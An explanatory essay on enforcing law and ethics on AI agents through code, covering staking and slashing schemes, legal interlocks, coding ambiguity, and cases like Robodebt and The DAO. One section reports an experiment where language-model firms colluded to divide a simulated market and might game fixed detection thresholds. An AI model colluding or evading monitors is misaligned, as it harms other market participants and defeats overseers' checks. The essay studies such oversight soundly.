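# Enforcing contested legal and ethical norms on AI agents through code

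## What it means to penalise an AI agent by code

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Several groups of researchers have proposed enforcing norms on such agents through software. A program would check an agent's conduct against coded conditions and, if the agent breached one, take its money, cut off its access or lower its standing without a person deciding first. Chaffer (2025) proposes one of the simplest versions in *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, a short paper about how people might keep control of an economy in which AI agents trade with one another.

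Chaffer proposes the Agentbound Token, a digital credential that belongs to a single agent. It establishes the agent's identity and changes with the agent's record of performance and compliance. An agent must lock its token as a deposit before taking on a high-risk task. In Chaffer's example, a trading agent locks a "market-compliant" token to get real-time data from a stock exchange. If the agent then manipulates the market, a program takes a proportionate share of the deposit, and repeat offences get the agent temporarily blacklisted. Elsewhere in the scheme, an agent loses reputation and some of its permitted tasks for minor breaches, while major breaches lead to full revocation and compulsory retraining. Chaffer calls the framework "purely theoretical", and the paper presents no prototype or data.

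The scheme combines code with human judgement. When an agent faces a large loss over a contested decision, a panel of human validators could judge whether its conduct fitted prevailing ethical frameworks, regional laws or emerging social norms, so that penalties reflect "contextual fairness rather than rigid code". People would also revise the compliance criteria when regulation changes and override penalties in "rare edge cases".

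Chaffer's proposal depends on human intervention being rare. But it is hard to define "manipulates the market" in a form that a program can test. If people have to step in whenever the law is unclear, or whenever ethical views or customs differ, the program handles only the easy cases, and Chaffer does not estimate how many of those there are. The proposal therefore leaves open how much of law, ethics and social practice code can enforce by itself.

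### The basic terms

The norms, or standards of conduct, in Chaffer's scheme come from law, ethical frameworks and social norms. Legislatures, courts and regulators make law, which varies by region. An ethical framework is a general account of what makes conduct right or wrong. Some frameworks start from duties, such as a duty not to deceive, and others judge an act by its consequences. A social norm is a pattern of conduct that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who don't. A single trade can meet one of these standards and breach another. For example, it may be legal but do more harm than good, or be legal and harmless but breach a custom that other traders take seriously.

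Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes its content in advance ("50 km/h"), whereas a standard leaves someone to judge the content in each case ("reasonable speed"). A program can compare a speed reading with 50, but to apply "reasonable speed" it needs either a person to judge the case or conditions about weather, traffic and visibility that somebody has chosen beforehand. Choosing those conditions turns the standard into a rule. A ban on orders above a certain size is a rule, while a ban on manipulation is much closer to a standard.

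A scheme like Chaffer's uses blockchains, which are records that many computers share and that no single computer can alter unnoticed. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs as written and can hold and transfer assets. A stake is a deposit that its owner locks in a smart contract as security for good conduct, and slashing is the automatic loss of some or all of that deposit. This arrangement appeals to anyone who wants fast enforcement, because the contract already holds the stake and nobody needs a court order or a bank's cooperation to collect it.

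A smart contract cannot observe events outside the blockchain, so it depends on an oracle, the person, group or system that tells it what happened. For the trading agent, an oracle might report an observation, such as that the agent placed and cancelled several thousand orders within a minute, or a legal conclusion, such as that the agent manipulated the market. A contract that slashes on the legal conclusion still runs exactly as written, but the oracle makes the judgement. Adding more oracles does not remove the problem, because they can cross-check whether the orders took place and still disagree about what the orders amounted to.

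An automated penalty is a loss of money, access or standing that software imposes when its conditions are met, without a human deciding first. Human choice is still involved, because somebody wrote the conditions. Any program that controls an agent's account or permissions can impose such a penalty, with or without a blockchain. Because an AI agent is not a legal person, the money it loses legally belongs to someone else, perhaps the deployer who put it into service or the user who gave it the task.

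### Blocking, penalising and training

A penalty is one way for code to enforce a norm. A program can also block the act, or developers can train the agent to be less inclined to attempt it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes part of this with older terms from research on groups of software agents, using "regimentation" for hard limits on what an agent can do and "enforcement" for monitoring and sanctions.

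A bank's payment agent with a spending ceiling shows how blocking works. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a software component, the legal interlock, that would check each of the agent's governed acts before it takes effect. The interlock can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person, or forward it to the system that holds the agent's live legal record. If a payment is above the ceiling, the interlock denies it and no money moves, so there is no breach to punish. The drawback is that a wrong denial stops a lawful payment before anyone can dispute it.

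Penalising an AI agent by code means letting a prohibited act go ahead and then imposing a consequence, such as a fine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in a simulated market where two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two goods. In every round each firm chose how much of each good to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could earn more by quietly dividing the market, one good each, than by competing. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, using models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. Severe collusion appeared in 50% of runs with no rules and in 44.4% of runs when the firms' instructions banned collusion. In the third condition, a program issued warnings, then fines rising from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, then temporary suspension from the market, and severe collusion fell to 5.6%.

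The reasoning behind the fines is ordinary deterrence. Let *p* be the chance that a breach leads to a sanction, *S* the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ the extra profit from colluding. A firm that cares only about money has no reason to collude if

*pS* ≥ Δπ.

If collusion brings in an extra $100 and the program catches one case in four, the sanction must be at least $400 to offset that gain on average. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the agent understands the norm or cares about it, which is why Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues think penalties are more dependable than instructions.

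The drop from 50% to 5.6% is large, and it held for every model and pairing tested. But firms under the penalty regime still set off the detector, drawing at least one warning or sanction in 81 of the 90 runs and 427 fines in all. They also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover it, so the fines may not account for the whole gap between the penalty regime and the written ban.

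A further limit is that the program checked for signs such as high concentration in each good and heavy specialisation by each firm, while competition law usually looks for an agreement between firms. The researchers also scored collusion by concentration and specialisation, so the experiment shows that firms moved away from the pattern that was fined. It does not show whether they could have colluded in a way the program did not fine, and the researchers list the gaming of fixed thresholds among the weaknesses of their design.

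The training example is an untested proposal from the same paper to use the record of warnings, fines and recoveries as feedback for further training of the model. An agent that learned the norm this way might follow it even where no program would fine it for a violation. Law-following AI, meaning an agent designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means, is based on the same hope.

Training is harder to inspect than a denial or a fine, which can leave a log entry that records the clause, its version and the verdict for a court to examine later. A trained disposition leaves no comparable record. Blycha and colleagues give this as a reason to use an interlock, a separate component that the agent cannot reach. They still regard training and the interlock as complementary, because the interlock has fewer actions to deny when the agent already follows the law.

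The written ban in the market experiment used none of these methods. It stated the norm to the models but attached no consequence to breaking it. Chaffer's scheme uses all of them. The program slashes an agent's deposit for past violations, the blacklist blocks its future actions, and the worst offenders are retrained.

### Three related proposals

Before proposing the Agentbound Token, Chaffer worked with four co-authors on a larger design, described in *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024). They propose a worldwide registry called ETHOS (Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System), which would sort agents into four tiers of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Smart contracts would compare reports about each agent with global and regional benchmarks. If an agent fell short, the contracts could move it to another tier, revoke its compliance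 certificates or freeze its deployment. People would vote on the benchmarks, and the votes of experts in the relevant field would count for more. People would also settle disputes, and a smart contract would then carry out the decision.

In one hypothetical dispute in the ETHOS paper, a relief agent sends supplies to large cities, where delivery is cheap, and neglects remote communities. The agent could meet every efficiency benchmark and still be accused of unfairness. Code can address that complaint only once people have agreed on what a fair distribution would be.

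*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting more of the law itself into code. Software would translate ethical rules, local laws and international laws into machine-readable constraints and compare an agent's planned or completed acts with them. Human experts would handle novel, high-stakes and morally complex disputes, and political processes in each country would decide who runs the registries and the adjudication.

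Their worked example is an agent that signs a full-time employment contract with a 16-year-old. The program detects a breach of the ban on full-time work by minors and reports that part-time hours or a delay until the person comes of age would cure it. The example works because the norm is a numerical rule. But in less strict settings, the operator may accept compliance with only a certain percentage of the rules, so a 90% threshold would pass an agent that broke one rule in ten, no matter which one. The claim that the check is faster than asking an outside authority also depends on the assumption that the laws are stable. And in their discussion of adjudication, Chaffer and colleagues hold that standards for agents cannot be "encoded ex ante as fixed rules" and have to emerge through institutions that people can challenge. That seems hard to reconcile with a module that encodes ethical rules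 in advance.

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, is the most cautious of the group about self-executing code. It would register every agent to an identifiable person or company, attach machine-readable contracts and policies to it, and run the interlock's check before each governed act. Coded clauses would handle thresholds, expiry dates, access permissions and spending ceilings. Standards such as reasonableness would stay in ordinary language, and a responsible person or a designated evaluator, which may be an AI model, would apply them. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations to test whether the design reduces harm.

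In Blycha and colleagues' method, the drafter leaves the legal text unchanged and pairs it with a coded clause whose content may be quite different. People who object that nobody can write "reasonable" or "good faith" as code are assuming, they say, that the code has to restate the legal text. In their hypothetical example, a contract obliges an agent to act "as a good agent", and the paired clause requires it to call home five times in every 24 hours for instructions on how many cinema tickets to buy, and to buy none if nobody answers.

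The reply succeeds as a point about drafting, but it concedes a good deal about how much code can enforce. The code in this example checks a related condition that the parties were content to use in place of the standard itself. An agent that makes its five calls and buys only what it is told to buy gets an "allow" verdict, and a responsible person or a court decides later whether it was a good agent.

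All four designs propose handing hard cases to people, and the same example shows a difficulty with this. The software needs some signal that a case is hard. In Chaffer's scheme the signal is a large, contested loss, and in the interlock it is a clause that cannot resolve the case or that calls for escalation. An agent that satisfies the coded condition but still behaves badly triggers neither signal. The parties to the ticket contract can guard against this by having an evaluator assess each purchase against the words "good agent" before it goes through, but the check then relies more on the evaluator's judgement than on the coded clause.

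## Turning a legal rule into code

To enforce even a rule as precise as a 50 km/h speed limit through code, a programmer must decide which roads and vehicles it covers, whether to exempt a driver taking someone to hospital, and which sensor readings prove the speed. The programmer must also decide whether ten minutes of speeding is one offence or many, which version of the limit applied that day, and how to calculate the fine. Anyone who codes penalties for AI agents has to make the same kinds of decisions, usually for norms that are less precise than a speed limit.

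### Counting offences and calculating the penalty

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how far programmers differ when they code the same speed limits. They gave 52 programmers a record of one car's speed over an hour-long commute and the limits along the route. Each worked alone to write a program that would count violations and issue mock tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor sample above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a Practical Ethics blog post on the experiment.

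The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks to write their programs. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), one group was told to implement "the letter of the law". Another group received a detailed written specification, checked by a computer scientist and an attorney, and a spoken briefing on it. Shay and colleagues found that the specification reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them.

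Some of the differences came from tolerance. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes a choice between ticketing every violation and following the intent of the law, which allows for minor infractions. The programmers also had to decide what counted as one offence. Suppose a sensor records speed once a second, and a car travels at 53 km/h in a 50 zone for three minutes, dipping to 50 for a second on two occasions. A program that treats every sample above the limit as an offence issues 178 tickets, which total $17,800 at $100 each. Counting unbroken stretches of speeding gives three tickets ($300), counting trips gives one ($100), and allowing a margin of 5 km/h gives none.

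Traffic law rarely had to settle how many tickets one stretch of speeding should bring, because a police officer takes a reading, stops the car and writes one ticket. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, report that a typical driver could have received over 500 tickets during a one-hour commute, on a route with at most two police cars on any day. They use this result to argue for keeping some human inefficiency in enforcement. The study's car exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit, so a program with no margin would have fined a driver who was trying to comply. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own enforcement programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

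The students had no legal training, and a real traffic authority would probably specify and test its software more carefully. That would narrow the range of results, but the authority would first have to decide what counts as one offence. This decision matters even more for software agents because they can act thousands of times a minute. If a smart contract takes 1% of a trading agent's original deposit for each manipulative order, the agent loses the whole deposit after 100 orders, which might take a few seconds. The agent loses only 1% if the contract treats the burst of orders as one scheme.

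The order in which a program applies a rule's terms can change the result. Suppose a rulebook sets a fine of $1,000, a 20% discount for owners who report the breach themselves, and a maximum of $700. If the program applies the discount first, the fine falls to $800 and the maximum then reduces it to $700. If it applies the maximum first, the discount then reduces the fine to $560. Each term is clear, but the amount owed is not, because the rulebook doesn't specify the order.

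In *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, Coppola (2026) found a gap like this in Italy's electoral law. Officials share out proportional seats within each constituency and skip any party or coalition that has already reached its national total. The law doesn't specify in what order to take these steps across constituencies. Coppola coded three readings and ran them on the votes from the 2022 general election. Under the reading that handles constituencies one after another, reversing their order replaced six deputies with six others, and 1,000 random orders produced 560 different outcomes. The reading that officials use in practice gives the same result in any order, apart from ties, and Coppola's program for it matched 389 of the 391 seats it covered.

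Coppola claims only that each reading fits the text as a procedure, not that a court would accept all three. Even so, a programmer who had only the statute could have written code that followed every sentence and produced different winners. Officials had settled which reading to use through practice, but someone coding a new rule for AI agents would have no such practice to copy.

### Scope and exceptions

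An early attempt to code a whole statute dates from 1986, when Marek Sergot and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program. A logic program is a set of if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. The Act's first rule translates fairly directly. A person is a British citizen if:

- the person was born in the United Kingdom,
- the birth took place after the Act came into force, and
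- at the time of the birth, the person's father or mother was a British citizen or was settled in the United Kingdom.

These conditions set the scope of the rule, and each one needs further rules before the program can apply it. The last condition, for example, needs rules about who counts as "settled".

Exceptions are harder to encode. Under the British Nationality Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A logic program usually handles this through negation as failure, which means it treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it from the facts it has. The program therefore treats the infant as a citizen as long as it has no proof to the contrary. If evidence emerges years later that neither parent qualified, the program will reach the opposite conclusion, and somebody will have to decide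 what happens to a person who has been living as a citizen.

When a penalty is automatic, the way an exception is coded decides who bears the burden of proof. Suppose an agent may exceed a trading limit in an emergency. If it exceeds the limit, a contract could slash the deposit unless the owner proves there was an emergency, or slash it only if someone proves there was none. Both versions contain the same exception, but they treat the agent differently when the evidence is missing.

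For *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) studied how people make such decisions by asking 15 small teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a program that advises debtors. That part lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, family support payments and certain student debts. A court can cancel the student debts if repayment would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt needs a separate check, so someone who owes child support still has to pay it but may get relief on a student loan.

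Only two of the 15 programs handled this structure correctly. Some teams thought people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. Others wrote programs that stopped once a user reported owing child support, so the user never learned about possible relief on other debts. One of the nine teams made up only of computer scientists got the structure right, as did one of the six that paired a computer scientist with a law student. The law students mostly understood the provision, but the outlines and flowcharts they gave their partners often didn't cover people with several debts.

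The teams also treated the hardship exception differently. None of the nine teams without a law student recognised it as ambiguous, and six of them asked users whether repayment would cause undue hardship. All six mixed teams recognised the ambiguity, and five of them adopted strict versions of the courts' tests, which were easier to code. If other translators do the same, coding a rule will tend to narrow its exceptions, and more people will pay penalties than the law requires.

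The participants were students who had at most five hours, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to large commercial projects. The study also had too few teams to show that lawyers make no difference. But it is evidence against the common assumption that a programmer will code a clear rule correctly, or that adding a lawyer to the team is enough to catch the mistakes.

### Which version of the rule applies

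The provisions that govern a change in the law are easy to miss. In 2015 South Korea replaced its employee and capital test for small and medium enterprises with one based largely on revenue. A separate transitional provision let firms that had qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018. A program with only the new definition would have reclassified some of those firms three years too early.

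Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, coded the Korean rules and compared the results with 10,901 yearly disclosures in which listed companies had stated whether they were small or medium enterprises. Agreement rose from 83–86% to 89–90% when the program included the transitional provision.

The provision is also unclear about what happened after March 2018. Firms that were still too large might have qualified for another three years of grace, or they might have lost their status at once. Bae adopted the second reading, and the companies' disclosures supported it in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings led to different results. The question remains open because a court could disagree with what companies did in practice. Code that imposed penalties automatically would still have had to apply one reading from the first day.

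### Evidence and the Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover what it believed were overpaid welfare benefits. By law, a person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme used tax records that gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year, and so could not establish fortnightly earnings. The scheme spread each total evenly across the fortnights, then left people to disprove the result with payslips or bank records, which could be several years old.

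Consider someone who earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and then loses their job. They earn nothing in the second half and claim benefits. Their earnings for the year are

13 × $2,000 = $26,000,

and dividing by 26 fortnights gives an average of $1,000. The program therefore treats them as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight in which they received benefits, when they actually earned nothing.

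The resulting debt can be illustrated with a simplified benefit of $600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A person with no earnings for 13 fortnights is entitled to the full $600 each fortnight, or $7,800 in total. If the program uses earnings of $1,000 a fortnight instead, it reduces the benefit by $400 to $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in total. It then reports an overpayment of $5,200, although the person received exactly what the law allowed.

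The program in this example uses an accurate tax record and does the arithmetic correctly, but it infers fortnightly earnings from an annual total, which works only for people with steady incomes. People on benefits often have irregular incomes, so the method was least reliable for the group it targeted. A smart contract enforcing an hourly trading limit would have the same flaw if its oracle supplied only daily totals.

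The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the legislation. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this and had to refund it. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

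Better programmers would probably not have prevented this. Escher and colleagues cite later assessments that traced the design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and save money. Those assessments also criticised the rushed development and lack of testing. The government had legal advice that the method was wrong, and automation let it apply the method to hundreds of thousands of people before a court stopped it.

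### Rules as Code and Catala

Rules as Code is a loose movement to publish or draft laws in a form that computers can process. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Diver finds no settled agreement on what the term covers. In modest projects, drafters label parts of a legal text so that computers can search it, or use code to test a policy before a legislature adopts it. A government agency might go further and use coded rules to deliver services. In the most ambitious version, a legislature would enact code as the law itself and enforce it automatically. Diver observes that most supporters do not want to go that far. Automatic penalties for AI agents are close to this version, so the successes of the more modest projects offer only limited support for them.

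Tax law has long been the leading practical example of turning legal rules into code. The French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, and the tax authority calculates what each person owes with a program in M, a language it created in 1990. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes that system as fragile and hard to maintain, and reports that researchers working with the authority reconstructed the exact meaning of M and designed a cleaner successor, M++. They also wrote a compiler, Mlang, which translates both languages into runnable programs. According to Bae, Mlang passed all 476 usable cases in the authority's private tests for 2018.

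Merigoux and colleagues designed another language, Catala, for translating tax and benefit statutes into code. The programmer places each piece of code next to the passage of law it implements, so that a lawyer can compare them line by line. Bae describes a check in which a Catala version of French family benefits matched the official simulator and exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca, an older coded model of tax and benefit law. In work on housing benefits, researchers used legal analysis and interviews to find small choices of interpretation that comparing the program's output with official figures might not have revealed.

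Lawyers may still hesitate to certify the code. In a small study for *Catala* (2021), French lawyers answered questions about a coded passage of US tax law, and many would not certify that the code did exactly what the law required. The researchers attributed this to the lawyers' unfamiliarity with US tax law, but they had also planted a bug in the code, so refusing to certify it was correct. The study was informal, but it suggests that readable code helps only reviewers who also know the law well.

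Language models now write much of this code, which makes checking it more important. Gorissen, in *Why have a rules-as-code programming language now that AI solved coding?*, argues that now that AI can write a formal version of a rule, the difficult part is finding someone who can read it and confirm that it is right. Gorissen works on L4, a language meant to make such code readable to lawyers, and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

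Bae's experiments give independent reasons to worry about how such programs are checked. Four language models wrote code for the Korean rules, and Bae graded each version against two standards: Bae's own program based on the law, and the companies' disclosures. Giving the models the right provisions appeared to help more when Bae graded against the program. Part of that difference follows from how Bae set up the comparison, but a program can still score well because its author and its examiner made the same assumption about the law.

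For an experiment reported in *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021) had legally trained people code the same provisions of Australian copyright law. Bae recounts that their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on what the key terms meant. Agreeing in advance makes the programs more consistent, but a court could still reject the agreed meaning.

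### Whether code is ambiguous too

Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, argues that putting a rule into code cannot eliminate ambiguity, even in theory. Supporters of smart contracts sometimes argue that it does, because a program has only one possible meaning. But a program is a string of symbols, and something outside it has to determine what the symbols do, such as a manual, a mathematical description of the language or a standard piece of software that runs it. People created each of these and agreed to treat it as authoritative, and they can change their minds.

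Grimmelmann illustrates this with the expression `3/2` in Python. In version 2.7 the result is 1, because the slash divides and discards the remainder. In version 3.7 the result is 1.5. The version determines the result, but the expression does not identify the version. If a penalty formula used that expression, upgrading Python could raise the fine by half without anyone editing the formula.

His main case is The DAO, an investment fund that ran through a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 someone used a bug in the contract to move about $60 million worth of Ether, the blockchain's currency, into a contract that they alone controlled. The code had permitted the transfer. After a heated debate, a large majority of users adopted a change to Ethereum that returned the money to the investors. A minority kept using the original blockchain, now called Ethereum Classic, on which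 the transfer still stands. The fund's written terms had deferred to the code on "the Ethereum blockchain", which after the split could mean either one.

The DAO clearly shows that a smart contract's results depend on people continuing to accept the system that runs it, but it is weaker evidence that the contract was ambiguous when the transfer took place. Although the investors had misunderstood the code, the machines running it all computed the same result, and the later argument was mostly about whether to accept that result. Grimmelmann answers that changing what a blockchain does with a program amounts to changing what the program means. Either way, a community that can reverse a theft can also reverse a penalty, so slashing is less final than it appears.

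Grimmelmann accepts that code is often far more definite than ordinary language once people have agreed how to run it, and that writing code can force drafters to think more precisely. Formal languages can therefore still be defended on the narrower ground that they remove some kinds of ambiguity, even if they cannot remove all of them.

The word "unless" is a good test of this defence. Ma and Wilson (2021), in *The Legislative Recipe*, discuss the work of Layman Allen, a legal scholar who had promoted symbolic logic in legal drafting since the 1950s. Take the rule "the agent loses its deposit unless its owner reports the breach within a day". On a one-way reading, failing to report costs the agent its deposit, but the rule makes no promise to an owner who does report, and another rule might still take the deposit. On a two-way reading, reporting also guarantees that the agent keeps it. In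 logical notation, with *R* for reporting and *L* for losing the deposit, the readings are:

- one-way: if not *R*, then *L*
- two-way: if not *R*, then *L*; and if *R*, then not *L*

A formal language makes the rule clearer because the drafter must choose between the one-way and two-way readings. But ordinary code can hide that choice again. If the program slashes the deposit when no report arrives, and contains no other penalty, it behaves as though the two-way reading were correct. The difference appears only when someone adds a rule that slashes deposits for another reason, and by then owners may rely on reporting as a complete defence.

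Allen found that the number of possible readings doubles with each conditional statement in a provision, and he counted eight for one section of an American sales statute. Courts generally adopted only one of them, because other sections supplied the context. A programmer could make the provision precise by choosing any of the eight, but seven would usually get the law wrong. Formal notation helps to list the readings, but choosing between them still requires legal knowledge.

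Faults can also go unnoticed in formal notation. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) examines mathematical problems in European traffic regulations and concludes that the drafters could have missed some of them even if they had written the rules in pseudo-code, a simplified programming language. An exact formula can have absurd consequences that nobody sees until someone works through an unusual case. Coppola's results show the benefit of running the rules on a complete set of data, since each clause of the Italian law seems clear when read alone.

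The narrower defence therefore holds for ambiguity in sentence structure, provided that someone with the authority to choose a reading does so and tests its consequences. Ma and Wilson point out that drafters usually create this kind of ambiguity by accident but often leave individual words vague on purpose. A translator who replaces "reasonable" with a number may remove flexibility that the legislature wanted.

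## When the meaning of the law is unclear

Laws can be unclear for several reasons, and deliberate vagueness is only one. The cause matters to a programmer who has to turn a law into the condition for a penalty, because some uncertainty disappears once a body with authority picks a meaning, while some returns with the next unusual case.

### No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Lawyers still use the example to distinguish several reasons a law can be unclear.

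A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, and vague when it has one meaning with no exact boundary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) illustrates the difference with "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and "tall", which has a single meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. In a council's rule, "vehicle" is ambiguous if it can mean either anything that carries people or only something with a motor. The council can remove this ambiguity by specifying that a vehicle must have a motor. The word would still be vague, because no exact amount of power turns a child's ride-on toy into a motor vehicle.

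General words have open texture, which means that they have clear cases but also cases their meaning does not settle, including some that nobody foresaw. Hart took the term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann and gave two reasons why law cannot escape it. Lawmakers don't know what combinations of facts the future will bring, and they have not decided what they want in situations they have never considered. A council in 1958 had no view on a delivery drone that hovers at knee height over the grass, so a judge who looks for the council's intention about it will find none.

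A gap is different because the law has no provision for the case. An ambulance is a vehicle by any ordinary meaning, though people often present it as a puzzle about the word "vehicle". The rule lacks an exception for emergencies. Redefining "vehicle" to exclude ambulances would be a poor solution, since it would also let a crew drive into the park to eat lunch.

Finally, a council can delegate the question by banning "vehicles that unreasonably disturb other visitors" and leaving magistrates to decide what counts as unreasonable. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) gives two reasons why legislators do this. People who disagree can vote for the same open wording, and that wording can adapt to circumstances that nobody could predict.

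Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, answered Hart in the same year with a harder case, in which some residents want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller concluded that readers need to know a rule's purpose even when its words seem plain. Hart's defenders can answer that the word is clear and the only question is whether to follow it. On either view the example is a problem for software, because a camera system that recognises trucks would report a breach without any sign that the case was hard.

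### Market manipulation by a trading agent

Chaffer's trading agent loses part of its deposit if it manipulates the market. "Manipulation" is unclear in all the ways that "no vehicles" is.

The word "manipulation" is ambiguous, since it can mean deceiving other traders or pushing a price away from the level that ordinary supply and demand would produce. A large buyer who announces its plans may move the price in this way without deceiving anyone. The word is also vague. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation covers trading that holds a price at an "abnormal or artificial level", but gives no figure. Finally, the word has open texture, meaning that it is unclear how it applies to cases lawmakers did not foresee. Lawmakers who banned misleading signals were thinking of signals that mislead people, but an agent might place a pattern of orders that misleads other firms' AI models and would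 not fool a human trader.

In Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the US Congress banned "manipulative or deceptive" devices that contravene the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission, delegating much of the law's content to the Commission and the courts. The American ban on spoofing has a gap: it covers anyone who places an order with "the intent to cancel" it before it is filled, but does not specify whose intent counts when an AI agent chose the order and no person knew about it.

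*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) suggests several ways to apply laws that depend on a mental state, such as intent, to AI agents. Investigators could infer intent from the agent's instructions and conduct, read the reasoning it wrote out before acting, or use research on the inner workings of AI models. Alternatively, a law for AI agents could drop the mental element and prohibit the act itself. The paper gives the example of a ban on knowingly making false statements to obtain property. An agent that never makes such statements complies with the ban, whether or not AI systems can have mental states.

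Ignoring intent works for false statements because they do harm even without it, but it works badly for spoofing because honest traders also cancel orders constantly as prices move. Intent separates them from spoofers, so a smart contract that ignored it and slashed deposits for cancelled orders would penalise ordinary trading.

### The argument from open texture

Critics of automated enforcement can turn these difficulties into an argument:

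1. An automated penalty needs a yes or a no in every case it covers.
2. In some of those cases the law has no settled answer.
3. In those cases, whoever writes or runs the program has to invent an answer.
4. Programmers and operators have no authority to make law.
5. Some automated penalties therefore punish people for breaking a law that no authorised body has made.

A designer might avoid the forced yes or no by giving the program a third output, "unsure", that sends the case to a person. Blycha and colleagues' interlock does this when it escalates an act. The third output helps with cases that the program flags as doubtful, though somebody still has to decide whether the deposit stays frozen in the meantime. It does not help with Fuller's truck, which the program would not flag.

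The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have rejected the claim that hard cases lack answers. He held that judges should look for the interpretation that best fits and justifies a community's past legal decisions, and that this search nearly always has a right result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the old objection that telling judges to apply a theory of justice achieves little until people agree on what justice means. It suggests that language models might help, because they learn the meanings of words from how the public uses them. But public usage would include the disagreement about justice. Even if Dworkin is right, a programmer needs an answer that someone can establish before the penalty applies, and an answer that competent judges still dispute doesn't meet that need.

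*Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes improving legal AI by checking its work against formally verified law, accepts that open texture is a problem and suggests two ways to deal with it. One is to concentrate on areas such as deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules. The other is to verify the structure of a legal judgement, for instance by checking that a court weighing constitutional rights has discussed every right affected. Structural checks would catch careless reasoning, but two careful arguments can pass every check and still reach opposite verdicts, so the checks alone cannot determine whether a program should impose a penalty.

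The premise about authority is the strongest part of the argument. On Hart's account, judges also make new law in hard cases. They can do so legitimately because they are appointed, are expected to give reasons and can be corrected by higher courts. None of these conditions applies to a programmer. However, private parties can agree to rules of their own. An exchange could announce that any agent that cancels more than 95% of its orders will lose its deposit, and traders would accept the rule by joining. The exchange would then be enforcing its contract, whether or not the cancelled orders legally counted as manipulation. The argument therefore applies to schemes that claim to enforce the law itself, and mostly not to private rules like this one.

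### Rules, standards and microdirectives

Law could avoid many of these problems by using precise rules everywhere, but rules cost more to write than standards, because someone has to investigate and decide before people act. Standards cost more to apply, both for courts and for people who pay lawyers to predict what a court will do. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow analyzed this trade-off as a choice about when to decide what the law requires.

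A simple version of the comparison uses *W* for the extra cost of writing a rule, *A* for the amount the rule saves each time someone applies it, and *n* for the number of times that happens. The rule is cheaper overall when

*nA* > *W*.

If a rule costs $100,000 more to write than a standard and saves $500 per case, it pays for itself after 200 cases. Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and similar from case to case, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied. The choice depends on how often the same kind of problem recurs, so the millions of orders that trading agents place are not enough to favour rules. Agents that keep finding new strategies may keep producing new kinds of problems.

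Kaplow also warned against confusing precision with simplicity. The common complaint that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct applies mainly to simple rules. A rule could in principle list thousands of circumstances.

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett developed that possibility in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). They predicted that rules and standards would both become obsolete once machines could make predictions easily. A legislature would state a goal, and software would determine what the goal requires in each situation and send people instructions before they act. These instructions, which they called microdirectives, would be as definite as rules and as sensitive to circumstances as standards. For example, a driver might see a speed limit calculated for the road and weather at that moment.

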